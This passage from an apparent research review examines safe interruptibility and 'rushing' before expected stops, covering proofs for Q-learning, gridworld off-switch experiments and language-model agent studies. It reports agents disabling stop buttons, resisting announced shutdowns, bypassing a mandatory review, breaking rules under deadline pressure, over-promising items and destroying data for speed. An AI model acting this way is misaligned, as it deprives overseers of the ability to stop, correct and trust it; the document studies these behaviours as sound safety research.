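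Agents that can see one another's actions are proved to ignore interruptions if they use an update like that of Q-learning or Safe Sarsa. Bob's car could then learn separately what happens when Adam brakes and what happens when he doesn't.

Agents that see only their own actions are not guaranteed to ignore interruptions. In the proof, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if they match. Agent B currently prefers 1, and its interruptions also force it to play 1. If agent A plays 0, it is rewarded only when B explores, B's random choice is 0, and no interruption takes effect. If B explores 20% of the time, this happens in 10% of rounds when there are no interruptions, but in only 1% when interruptions take effect 90% of the time. Agent A's estimate of the value of playing 0 therefore depends on how often B is interrupted.

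The remedy is to send every agent a signal whenever any of them has been interrupted, and to leave those steps out of learning. The remaining steps are a fair sample of the outcomes, because an interruption here depends on the state and the actions, not on what happens afterwards. The deletion described above went wrong because it removed one particular outcome, the fast tool jamming.

The guarantee covers only individual updates. Interruptions may still lead agents to visit some states more than others, which can tip them towards one stable pattern of behaviour where several are possible. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved their results for agents that store their estimates in tables, and left neural networks to later work.

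### An ideal agent that can be stopped

A common worry concerns systems much more capable than tabular Q-learning. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued that a highly intelligent agent may resist shutdown because being shut down would reduce its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong set out to show that even an agent far more capable than any that could be built need not resist shutdown.

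One proof starts from an agent that Lattimore and Hutter described in 2011. The agent has a list of every computable environment without randomness, and it follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen. Now and then it acts at random for a while, in case its current model is wrong. No computer could run this agent, but it can in principle learn any regularity that a program could produce.

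Interruptions may prevent the agent from seeing evidence that would rule out a wrong model. To find that evidence, it needs a long enough uninterrupted stretch of random actions. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often, so that θ, the probability that it obeys an interruption, could rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). At the original exploration rate, θ could have risen only as 1 − 1/log(log t), which after a million steps means obeying about 62% of the time instead of 93%. They then proved that such uninterrupted stretches keep occurring forever, so the agent eventually discards any wrong model that would keep reducing its reward. The agent is weakly safely interruptible.

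This refutes the claim that highly intelligent agents must resist interruption, but it does not show that capable agents will accept being stopped. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objected that the method changes only what an agent learns after an interruption. The method does not cover an agent that foresees an interruption before ever experiencing one. He added that an agent able to reflect on its own design would have no reason to keep the code that makes it interruptible.

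The first objection matters little for an agent that starts with an empty table, because such an agent can only learn to expect interruptions by experiencing them. But it matters a great deal if the agent can understand an announcement. If the manager tells the coding agent in the morning that she will pause it at five, the agent can plan around the pause on its first day, before any update rule has processed an interruption.

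Other researchers have tried changing the goal instead of the learning algorithm. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a procedure for rewriting a goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates to that goal. The paper includes a proof that the rewritten goal is also interruptible and that, under a stated condition, the rewriting does not reduce performance.

### What this means for an agent that might rush

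Orseau and Armstrong wrote about agents that avoid or seek interruptions, but their results also apply to rushing. In the earlier choice between a careful ten-step route and a quick four-step one, a chance of being stopped at each step made the quick route look better. If a stop only replaces the agent's next action with "wait", Q-learning eventually leaves that chance out of its estimates. It estimates the value of each careful step using the best action available afterwards, which is the next careful step, rather than the "wait" that the interruption forces. The agent then prefers the careful route however often people stop it, unless its discount factor alone is low enough to make it hurry.

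The incentive to lock in work also disappears. The proof holds for any rule about when to interrupt, including one where a manager is reluctant to pause the agent while the website is half-moved. In the long run, Q-learning assigns no extra value to the half-moved website for making a pause less likely.

Whether Q-learning learns to rush depends on how the training system records a stop. If it records the five o'clock pause as the end of the attempt, there is no next state, and Q-learning's target changes from r + γ max Q(s′, a′) to r. The estimate then leaves out everything the agent could have earned after five, so Q-learning learns to rush just as Sarsa would. The same happens when a deadline is part of the task, but in that case a good learner should hurry.

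The theorems offer less protection against irreversible steps. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, but an agent that deletes the old tables can't return to its earlier state unless the engineers restore them between attempts. The result for the ideal agent allows for mistakes that nobody can undo, but its definition compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. An agent that deleted the tables on its first day would therefore meet the definition as long as it then did the best it could without them.

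An agent may also rush early in training, before the guarantee applies. Suppose the chance of a stop is 20% per step and every estimate starts at zero. The agent finishes 41% of its attempts at the quick route but only 11% of its attempts at the careful one. It will probably discover the quick route's reward of 0.8 long before it has good evidence of the careful route's reward of 1, and until then the quick route looks better.

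Even a perfectly trained agent of this kind would prepare poorly for an expected interruption. It acts as if nobody will ever stop it, so it has no reason to skip its tests, but it also has no reason to save its state or write a note for the morning. It might well start on the largest table a minute before the interruption.

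## What do agents trained with interruptions do in gridworlds and simulations?

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa describe where learning ends up after unlimited training. To see what agents learn in a finite time, researchers have used simple physics simulations and *gridworlds*, boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Most of the experiments below date from 2017 to 2019, and their agents are tiny by current standards, but on a small board researchers can work out the best behaviour by hand and compare it with what the agent did. Nearly all the experiments measure *avoidance*, in which the agent makes a stop less likely by disabling the mechanism or keeping out of its reach, and few give the agent any way to rush.

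### A detour to the button

In the off-switch gridworld of Leike and colleagues, the agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and an attempt lasts at most 100 steps. A tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent unless the agent has already pressed a button. A stopped agent keeps losing 1 point per step until the attempt ends.

The direct route takes 8 steps, so the agent earns 50 − 8 = 42 if the tile lets it through. If the tile halts the agent, it loses 100. Without discounting, the average is (42 − 100) / 2 = −29. The detour to the button takes 12 steps and always earns 38, so an agent that maximises its score should press the button. Being halted lowers the score by 142 points and the detour lowers it by only 4, so pressing would give a higher average score even if the tile halted the agent in just 3% of attempts.

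Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to leave the button alone, walk straight to the goal and accept being halted. They measured this with a second score, hidden from the agent, that counted only uninterrupted attempts. An agent that walks straight scores 42 on this measure, and one that presses the button scores 38.

The researchers trained two kinds of neural-network agent for a million steps each. A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts the agent's policy based on the results of its current behaviour. Rainbow is an elaborate, off-policy version of Q-learning. According to DeepMind's summary of the work, *Specifying AI safety problems*, A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went directly to the goal. The researchers ran each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training sometimes collapsed.

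Rainbow's result depended on which action was recorded when the agent was interrupted. The tile halts the agent by replacing its move. When the agent proposes "left", towards the goal, the mechanism substitutes "up", into a wall, so the agent stays where it is. If Rainbow had recorded "left", every halted attempt would have added more than ninety records of going left and getting nowhere, while each successful attempt would have added one record of getting through, so the corridor would have looked almost impassable. Leike and colleagues changed the program to record "up", the executed move, so that the wasted steps counted against a move the agent had not chosen. The proofs for Q-learning also assume that the executed action is recorded, and engineers could easily break this assumption by logging the action a model chose instead.

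A2C is avoiding the interruption rather than rushing, because pressing the button slows the agent down and the board has no quick, risky route to the goal. The board is also a poor test of stops that an agent can foresee exactly. Leike and colleagues warn that their hidden score can fail if the agent knows beforehand whether the tile will halt it. The agent could then walk straight to the goal on the safe attempts and press the button only on the others, losing just 4 points each time. Researchers have since put language models on the same board, for example in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026).

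### When the stop ends the attempt

An off-policy agent also avoids stops that end the attempt. On one board in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), an off-switch ends the attempt after two steps unless the agent disables it by touching it. A yellow light comes on one step before the shutdown, so the stop is announced. An ordinary Q-learning agent disabled the switch and went on to the goal. Unlike Rainbow, it could not link the stop to any one of its moves and could learn only from the attempt ending with no reward. The agent had time to disable the switch but not to reach the goal before the shutdown, so the experiment shows avoidance and could not have shown rushing.

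Turner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a penalty. Besides its main task, the agent learns how well it could pursue 30 other goals with randomly generated rewards, and it loses points for any action that changes those abilities much compared with doing nothing. Since an agent that is shut down can't pursue any goal, avoiding a shutdown is a large change. A version that looked only one step ahead still disabled the switch, because doing nothing for one step would have left it time to disable the switch on the next. A version that looked nine steps ahead left the switch alone. So when a stop is announced in advance, a penalty on resisting it has to look at least as far ahead as the stop.

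Riedl and Harrison measured how much their Q-learning agent gained by disabling its stop button. The agent earned 10 points for every step on its work square and lost 1 for every step elsewhere. Each trial lasted 1,000 steps, during which a simulated person walking a set route pressed the button about 50 times.

| Interruptions | Does the agent disable the button? | Points per trial |
|---|---|---|
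| None | No | 9,967 |
| Only after training | No | 5,655 |
| During training | Yes | 9,945 |
| During training, with a simulation | No | 9,967 |
| During training, with a simulation but an abrupt return | No | 9,758 |

Disabling the button took the agent two extra steps away from its work and reduced its reward by 22 points. Leaving the button active reduced its reward by about 4,300 points. The agent in the second row never touched the button because it had never learned to expect the presses, and it lost over 40% of its reward.

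The remedy in the fourth row hides the interruption from the agent. When the person presses the button, the system disconnects the agent's sensors and controls from the real board and connects them to a simulated copy. The agent keeps working and earning points there while the person steers the real robot.

Returning control is harder, because the robot may be far from its work by then and the agent would lose points walking back. Riedl and Harrison's system therefore runs two copies of the agent. One copy, which has stopped learning, walks the real robot back to work while the other stays in the simulation and keeps learning. When the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, the system transfers what the simulated copy has learned to the copy controlling the robot and deletes the simulated one. The agent's recorded reward was the full 9,967 points,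 although the real robot spent 263 steps away from its work.

Without this gradual return, the agent lost about 200 points walking back. It still left the button alone on this board, but when the button was one square further up and steps away from work carried no penalty, it learned to disable the button every time. So even a small remaining loss from interruption can be enough to teach an agent to avoid it when disabling the button loses the agent little reward.

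The simulation compensates the agent, like the compensatory rewards that Armstrong proposed, except that nobody has to calculate the amount. It has to match the real task closely, because if the work were easier in the simulation, the agent could learn to seek interruptions. Riedl and Harrison have no proof that the method always works, and they say it offers no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and change its own code.

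Möhn's evidence, from a standard exercise called cart-pole, is weaker. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. Möhn trained Sarsa and Q-learning agents in the ordinary version and in one where an attempt ended whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right. To make the comparison fair, Möhn discarded everything from the ordinary version after the cart first crossed that line.

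With interruptions, the cart's average position moved left, away from the line, from −0.056 to −0.116 for Sarsa and from −0.074 to −0.160 for Q-learning. Both shifts were small, less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the cart's position in the ordinary version. The positions also became less spread out, so the agents may mostly have learned to stay near the middle. If the shift is real, the agents were avoiding the line, which is unsurprising even for Q-learning because each interruption ended the attempt.

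Möhn initially concluded that interruptions noticeably changed both algorithms' behaviour. After repeating the experiments with ten times as much data and fixing flaws that others had pointed out, Möhn replaced that conclusion with a list of questions, including whether discarding the later steps was enough for a fair comparison and whether the results had stabilised.

### Newer agents, and a way to make them indifferent

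Agents in more recent experiments still avoid being stopped. In a gridworld experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation*, the agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down, to reach a goal worth 32 points. It could disable either tile by pressing a button. One of the tiles was the official way to shut the agent down, and the agent could also refuse that shutdown.

Over 64 training runs, a standard agent refused the official shutdown 78% of the time and accepted it 6% of the time when both tiles were active. When Hudson, the paper's author, removed the option to refuse, 62.5% of the agents pressed the button for the official tile instead, and none accepted a shutdown. Adding a reward of 128 for accepting, four times the value of the goal, raised acceptance only to 9%, probably because the agents had seldom tried accepting. Before the main training, they had practised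 on 512 example attempts in which the agent always refused. Agents trained on the paper's rewritten goal had practised on the same examples but accepted 89% of the time, close to the maximum of about 90%.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, compares ending an attempt with overriding an action. In a small simulated world, an agent can do its own task for a reward of r per step, or bring water to someone who asks for it and receive R = 3. If the agent is about to cause harm, for example by letting a request expire, a supervisor either ends its attempt or carries out the right action in its place. The agent can also switch the supervisor off. Balogh shows that when attempts end, switching her off pays if R/r falls below

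γ³p / (1 − γ + γp)

where p is the probability of a new request at each step. With γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, this is about 0.82, so the agent gains from switching her off once its own task pays more than about 3.7 per step. With r = 6, the agents whose attempts she ended often switched her off in every run. The agents whose actions she corrected almost never did.

But the corrected agents never learned to bring the water, because the supervisor did it for them. This is a drawback of the approach in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. An agent that learns nothing from being stopped won't learn to avoid stops or the mistakes that led to them.

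Another line of work tries to make agents indifferent to how long they run. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) use boards where an agent can press a button to make its attempt last longer. Their training reward penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing the same length of attempt, so the agent learns to choose at random between a short attempt and a long one. It also learns to pursue its goal effectively within either length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents behave the same way on boards they have not seen. An October 2026 update of the paper reports that they did, and that they pursued their goals 11% better than ordinary agents with one training algorithm and 17% better with another.

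These agents have little reason to avoid a stop, but they may still rush, because training an agent not to care how long it runs does not stop it from cutting corners in the time it has. In the earlier example of the careful and quick routes, an agent that knows its attempt will last six steps pursues its goal effectively by taking the quick one.

### Hurrying before a known end

Pardo and colleagues come closest to testing how agents behave before a stop they can predict. In their driving game, suppose the car is one slot from the exit. With one step left, the agent should overtake, which succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for queueing. With two steps left, it should queue first and overtake only if the queue hasn't moved, which succeeds 90% of the time. Overtaking from the start has a lower success rate, 88%, because a crash ends the attempt. If the car is nine slots away with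 nine steps left, it has to advance at every step. Overtaking every time succeeds about 13% of the time and queueing every time about 0.2%.

The agent that could see the remaining time learned this pattern, which is rushing as defined at the start. The experiment isolates rushing well because the agent chose differently from the same position on the road when only the time left had changed. But the deadline is part of the task, so hurrying is also the best strategy.

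Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In attempts of 300 steps, an agent that could see the remaining time learned to throw the robot forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The jump gains a little distance but would end in a fall if the simulation continued. The agent leaves the robot in a state from which nobody could resume the work, and it loses no reward because the attempt ends before the fall.

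A game with two states shows the same incentive in its simplest form. The agent starts in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B and loses 1 for every step it spends there. Without a time limit, the agent should never jump. With a time limit that it can see, it should wait until the last step and then jump, because the attempt ends before it loses anything.

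Here the expected end makes a harmful, irreversible action worthwhile for the agent without making it rush or front-load its work. A database agent whose score is final at 5:00 might similarly delete a backup at 4:59 if the deletion earned points and the consequences came after 5:00. A test that checks only for skipped steps would miss this risk.

Agents sometimes respond to a deadline by staying still. On another of Pardo and colleagues' boards, each move loses the agent a point, staying still loses none, and an attempt lasts three steps. An agent that could see the time went to the nearest goal if it could get there, and otherwise stayed where it was. An agent that could not see the time always set off for the nearest goal, even when it could not reach it in time.

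### Estimating what lies beyond the cut

When a time limit is only a convenience for training, engineers don't want the agent to learn any of this. The method that Pardo and colleagues propose, *partial-episode bootstrapping*, changes what the algorithm records at the cutoff. *Bootstrapping* means updating an estimate partly from another estimate, as Q-learning does when it adds the value of the next state to the reward just received. Normally an algorithm leaves out the next state's value when an attempt ends. Partial-episode bootstrapping leaves it out only if the task itself has ended:

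target = r, if the task itself ended the attempt

target = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including when a time limit cut the attempt off

Here r is the reward just received and V(s′) is the estimated value of the state the agent had reached. If engineers cut off an attempt at the careful route after step 6, and there is no discounting, an ordinary algorithm records a target of 0 for that step because no reward has arrived. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the target is the estimated value of having six steps done and four to go, which is 1 if the estimate is accurate. The cutoff then gives the agent no reason to prefer the quick route.

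On the board with three-step attempts, one goal was worth 50 points and the other 20. An ordinary Q-learning agent went to whichever was closer, even when that goal was worth less. Partial-episode bootstrapping changes how the algorithm records the cutoff. With that change alone, the agent learned to go to the 50-point goal from anywhere on the board, although many of its training attempts were too short to reach it.

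The method also worked with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm. A Hopper agent trained on 200-step attempts learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In another task, an agent had to push a cube to one target after another. It trained on 50-step attempts, usually long enough to reach one target, and then did far better over 1,000 steps than an agent trained without the method.

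When a stop ends the attempt, how the algorithm records the end matters more than whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. Turner and colleagues' off-policy agent learned to disable its switch, while PPO, an on-policy algorithm, learned to keep hopping as if no cutoff existed. Pardo and colleagues say the method suits any early end that does not come from the task itself. That would include a manager's pause at five o'clock, if the agent is supposed to resume work in the morning.

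The method depends on how well the agent estimates what lies beyond the cutoff. If every attempt started at step 1 and ended at step 6, the agent would never see the reward at step 10, and its estimate would be a guess. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting attempts from many different points so that the agent also experiences the later stages. Too high an estimate would have the same effect as too large a compensatory reward.

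### Why no experiment found lock-in

None of these experiments could have isolated lock-in. An agent benefits from lock-in only when the losses from stopping it can change someone's decision, and in these simulations every stop follows a fixed rule, such as a coin toss, a timer, a line on the floor or a person walking a set route.

Some of the gridworlds include irreversible actions, but not together with interruptions. In one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, a box stands between the agent and its goal, and the shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. A2C and Rainbow both took the shorter route because each extra step lost them a point. Turner and colleagues' ordinary Q-learning agent did the same in a similar gridworld. These agents had no interruption to expect, so their behavior shows disregard for irreversibility, not an attempt to act before being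 stopped.

A test of lock-in could combine the box with an off-switch. Once in the corner, the box would block a corridor that other workers needed, and the corridor would stay blocked until the agent finished its task. A simulated supervisor would be less willing to stop the agent while the corridor was blocked. Researchers could compare these agents with others whose supervisor stopped them at the same average rate, whether or not the corridor was blocked. Both routes around the box would have to take the same number of steps, so that rushing could not explain any difference. If agents pushed the box into the corner more often under the reluctant supervisor, they would be showing lock-in.

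## Do language-model agents hurry when they expect to be stopped?

The gridworld agents learned about stops from repeated experience. A language model can read an announcement of one, and its training text contains many examples of people working to deadlines. If it is told it will be paused at five o'clock, it might hurry, hand over its work or carry on as before.

The closest evidence comes from agents that expect to run out of space and agents under deadlines. Other tests check whether language models interfere with an off-switch, but those measure resistance rather than hurrying.

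### Running out of room

A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit, measured in tokens, is its *context window*. As an agent works, the window fills with its instructions, its notes and the output of every program it has run. When the window is full, the agent cannot continue unless something clears space, so an agent that tracks its remaining space can see this interruption coming.

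Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, seems to have tracked how much of its context window was left, but inaccurately. Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin around the model, and its announcement listed the way the model manages its own context window among the behaviours that had fascinated its engineers. According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, the engineers saw the model take shortcuts and finish tasks too early when it estimated that it was near the end of its window.

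This fits the definition of rushing, because the agent's work got worse as the stop it expected came closer. It expected that stop too early, since the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave exact but wrong figures. To fix this, Cognition switched on a test version with a one-million-token window but capped the agent's actual use at 200,000 tokens. The model then expected plenty of room, although it had no more than before, and it stopped taking shortcuts. This suggests that the agent hurried because it expected to run out of room, not because the window was actually full.

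The same model also prepared for the stop. In *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, Kellogg (2025) summarises Cognition's account that the model wrote its thoughts and observations into files and summarised aggressively near the end. Such notes serve as a handover if the next agent can work from them.

Anthropic's engineers also saw the early finishing and called it "context anxiety". The term refers only to the behavior. In a post on building whole applications with agents, Anthropic compares two remedies. In *compaction*, a program replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues. In a *context reset*, a new agent starts with an empty context window and a written handover describing the state of the work and the next steps. Sonnet 4.5 still finished early under compaction, so the engineers had to use resets.

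The model hurried even though compaction would have let it resume its work from the summary. This looks more like a habit than a sensible response to its situation, perhaps one learned from training attempts that ended at a token limit.

The post on applications says the next model put through the same tests, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed that behavior on its own", and the engineers went back to one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes a stronger claim: with the same *harness* (the program that feeds a model its inputs and carries out its commands), the behaviour was gone in Opus 4.5 and the resets had become "dead weight".

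These are engineers' observations, with no counts of how often the model hurried, and Anthropic does not explain what changed between the two models. Careless work late in a long job can also happen because models tend to lose track of the task as the context window fills, whatever they expect. Cognition's fix is the best evidence that expectation mattered, because it changed what the model expected without changing how much space it could use. Two models from 2025 are also a poor guide to the ones that companies use at the end of 2026.

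### Does an agent notice the clock?

A model can count tokens to track how many it has left, but the text it reads doesn't show clock time unless someone adds it.

Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had language-model agents negotiate against a time limit. Some agents learned the total time only at the start, some saw the number of seconds left at every turn, and some got a reminder at every turn that time was pressing, without a number.

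Agents told the limit only once often failed to adapt to it. The reminders worked better than the countdown, clearly so at the six-minute limit and also across all the time limits combined, even though the reminders contained no information about the time. The same agents did well when the limit was set in turns instead of seconds. So they could negotiate under a limit, but they could not reliably turn a clock reading into a change of strategy. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate and control how long their own work takes, cites similar failures in agents that had timestamps to read.

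This suggests that warning the coding agent at nine in the morning might have no effect on what it does at 4:40 in the afternoon. The warning then wouldn't lead it to skip tests, but it wouldn't lead it to prepare a handover either. Repeating the warning every few minutes is more likely to change what the agent does, but the negotiation experiments don't show whether the change would be for the worse. They measured whether agents adapted in time to reach a deal, and good negotiators settle before a deadline.

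*Late but Valuable* (2026), a paper on how deadlines change the value of a model's reasoning, cites a plain case of rushing from Wu and colleagues, in which models under time pressure stopped reasoning and gave wrong answers. It also cites cases where less thinking was better. On Gaia2, a set of tests with a simulated clock, models did worse on time-sensitive tasks at a higher effort setting than at a lower one. Lower effort also beat higher effort under a 512-token limit, mostly because the models finished before reaching it. As in the driving game, a quick method can be the right one when little time is left.

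### Breaking a rule to meet a deadline

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment with deadlines, tests whether pressure makes agents do something they know is forbidden. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy or spread themselves. Each scenario gives the agent a task and two simulated tools meant to complete it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and explain the harm it would do.

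Every call to the safe tool returns an error that the agent is told is not its fault, so it can finish the task only by breaking the rule. If it doesn't break the rule, it receives up to twelve messages, each more pressing than the last and from increasingly senior people. In the version about time, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, while the threatened losses, the urgency of the wording and the frequency of progress checks increase. The researchers ran the same scenarios with five other kinds of pressure. In one of these, the agent receives hints and then warnings that it will lose functions, come under closer oversight and be replaced, which is the closest the benchmark comes to announcing a stop.

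The table shows the share of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool at least once, for five of the twelve models and for the average across all twelve.

| Model | Before any message | With deadline messages | With messages about replacing the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
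| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% | 80.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.4% | 45.3% |

Deadlines appear to more than double the rate of rule-breaking, but some of that increase may only reflect extra chances to break the rule. An agent has at most 12 turns before the first message and up to 156 by the end, and a single use of the forbidden tool counts. If o3 had an independent 2.2% chance of using the tool at each of the thirteen stages, it would use it in 25% of scenarios, twice the measured rate under deadlines. Assuming independence probably overstates the effect of extra chances, since a model that has resisted once in a scenario will probably resist again. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39%, but the measured rate was 80%, so the messages clearly affected it.

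The subject of the messages seems to have mattered much less. The average misuse rates for the six kinds of pressure, which include money and scarce computing resources, range from 42.8% to 49.0%. Averaged over the six, 58% of the misuse had happened by the end of the first and mildest message. Since the mildest deadline in the time version is more than six months away, much of the effect can hardly come from a shortage of time. The names of the tools made a bigger difference. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name while keeping the warnings raised the average rate over all kinds of pressure from 46.9% to 64.2%.

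The choice in PropensityBench also differs from the choice to rush. A coding agent that skips its tests at 4:40 has a slow method that works and picks a fast one, whereas in PropensityBench the permitted method is broken, so the agent must either fail or break a rule while senior people insist on a result. Giving up is the right response here, and GPT-4o did so at about half of the pressure levels. This is similar to what the manager would want at five o'clock, which is for the agent to leave the job unfinished and say so.

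*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes a choice closer to the coding agent's. An agent with too little time or too few steps left for every required check must either fail the task or skip some checks. The paper's main experiments, however, mix time pressure with other pressures. In one example, the rules forbid flights, but the user asks for a trip that only a flight could complete by the deadline. Jiang and Tang report that agents gave up safety to finish the task, and that models with more advanced reasoning did so faster and wrote justifications for it.

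In their preliminary test, agents planned trips under a list of rules for more than fifty steps, while tests of this kind usually take ten to twenty. Nobody corrected the agents or added a deadline, but they still broke more rules than in shorter runs. An agent about to reach a deadline is often also far into a long job, so anyone who wants to measure rushing has to compare agents that are equally far into the same work.

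### Promising the same item twice

The closest result on lock-in comes from *BazaarBench* (2026), which simulates an online marketplace where language-model agents buy and sell for their owners. Agents built on five models agreed to 1,921 deals when their instructions included sales targets and deadlines, compared with 1,457 without them. With the targets and deadlines, agents on all five models also tried more often to promise one item to several buyers (107 attempts in total, compared with 71), although the instructions did not ask them to break any rules.

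Part of this increase may follow from the extra trade. The number of deals rose by 32%, and if double promises had risen at the same rate, there would have been about 94. The remaining 13 are harder to explain that way. Because the targets and the deadlines were introduced together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

The agents in the simulation over-committed under pressure to sell, and nobody was deciding whether to stop them. But if an owner switched off an agent like this halfway through the day, she might find two buyers waiting for one item, and that sort of loss makes people reluctant to stop an agent.

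None of these studies isolates lock-in. They also don't show front-loading, because none compares the order in which agents take the same steps when they expect to be stopped and when they don't.

Such comparisons matter because some agents take fast, irreversible steps even when nobody is about to stop them. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) includes a scenario much like the company's database job. The agent can alter the old database structure step by step or replace it in one go, which destroys data. Replacing it earns 2 extra points for speed but loses 10 on a hidden score, and the instructions describe this option only as faster. With a fixed prompt and no warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each chose it in all five of their final attempts. A manager who saw this shortly before a planned five o'clock pause could easily conclude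 that the agent was rushing to finish before the pause.

### The off-switch board in words

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, by Çağatan and Zhao, tests language models on a text version of Leike and colleagues' off-switch board, where one tile may halt the agent and a button disables that tile. The models received a map made of characters and a list of possible moves, but no explanation of the goal, the rewards or what the tiles did. Each model made 100 attempts of at most 50 steps. The observed score covers every attempt, while the hidden score excludes those the tile interrupted.

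| Agent | Hidden score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.92 | −46.55 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.77 | −33.36 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.41 | −8.92 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.27 | −1.64 |
| An agent that always walks straight to the goal | 42 | about −4 |
| An agent that always presses the button first | 38 | 38 |

The last two rows are calculations for comparison. They assume that a halted agent loses a point per step until the fiftieth.

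No model's observed score came close to 38, so none pressed the button reliably. The two GPT models scored low mostly because they failed to find the goal, so their scores are weak evidence of how they respond to off-switches. GPT-4.1-mini scored about −50, the score for wandering until time runs out. GPT-5-mini's hidden score matches that of an agent that reaches the goal in about a third of its uninterrupted attempts and wanders in the rest.

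Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores almost the same as an agent that walks straight to the goal and accepts the risk of a halt. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had misunderstood the board. It mistook the interruption tile, marked with the letter I, for an item to collect, walked onto it, and after the halt concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Its good score is therefore not evidence that it would leave an off-switch alone if it recognised one. Çağatan and Zhao later trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but on four other boards, so they did not test whether rewards would teach a language model to press the button.

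Gallego gave models more information about the same board, including coordinates and how the moves work, but nothing about safety. With only an instruction to reach the target efficiently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the twelve-step route through the button and scored 38. Asking it to reason step by step or letting it revise its strategy based on its rewards made no difference.

Gallego then added a danger signal, a single bit after each step that marked whether the step had been unsafe, as stepping on the button was. After every three attempts, the model reviewed them and rewrote a short list of rules for itself. Within a round or two, Claude stopped using the button, took the eight-step route and scored 42. It did the same when half of all harmless steps set off false alarms. The results for Gemini 3 Flash were too noisy to show an effect. Its median score was 13 or 14 with every method, and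 individual results ranged from 0 to 42.

Gallego's description of the model's rules as correct reasoning about hidden dangers seems generous for the off-switch. Claude's rules describe the button as "a dangerous hazard", treat the interruption tile as safe, open ground, and attribute the halted attempts to the environment. None of them is about letting people stop the agent, so they would probably not help if the agent found another way to avoid a stop. Qwen's misreading and Claude's rules both led to acceptable behaviour on this board, but neither showed an understanding of why it was acceptable.

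One of Gallego's text scenarios applies the same problem to office work. An agent releases software, and a mandatory review halts the release half the time. The agent can submit to the review or bypass it. With a fixed prompt, both models bypassed it in all five of their final attempts. Claude's completed releases scored 47 with or without the review, so the bypass saved no steps but removed the risk of a halt. By the definitions used here, the agent was resisting a stop, not rushing, although a manager might see the skipped review as haste. With danger signals, both models went back to submitting their work for review.

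### Shutdowns announced in advance

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that a shutdown was coming before the work was done. Some models interfered with the shutdown to finish, sometimes despite instructions to allow it, while others rarely interfered. How often models interfered depended strongly on wording, including how plainly the instructions told the model to accept the shutdown and whether they mentioned its survival.

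Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind had already replied in 2025 to an earlier report of these results, arguing that unclear instructions explained much of the behaviour. The models had been told to finish a job and to allow a shutdown, but not which took priority. When the researchers specified that the shutdown did, the interference they had been studying stopped.

This is a strong argument against the idea that the models were trying to preserve themselves, but it is less reassuring, because instructions at work are often unclear. A manager who tells a coding agent "finish the migration today" in the morning and "I'll pause you at five" at noon has unintentionally created the same kind of conflict. Ambiguity also may not explain all of the interference, since Schlatter and colleagues saw some even under explicit instructions.

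Their experiment has most of what a test of rushing would need, since the agent learns about the stop while it still has work to do. It lacks tasks that the agent can do either slowly and carefully or quickly and carelessly, and a grade for the quality of the work. Researchers could keep the warning, put the switch out of the agent's reach, and compare the work done after the warning with work at the same point in runs without a warning.

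## Would off-policy learning remove the incentive in language-model agents?

Training a language model off-policy may not remove its reason to rush, because whether a learning method is on-policy or off-policy does not predict what an agent learns, for reasons Langlois and Everitt showed in 2021. Safe Sarsa, for example, is on-policy but ignores interruptions as completely as Q-learning does. Leike and colleagues had suspected that the difference between the two kinds of method explained how agents respond when something alters their actions. On their off-switch board, the off-policy agent walked past the button and the on-policy agent pressed it.

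### Objectives that agree until somebody intervenes

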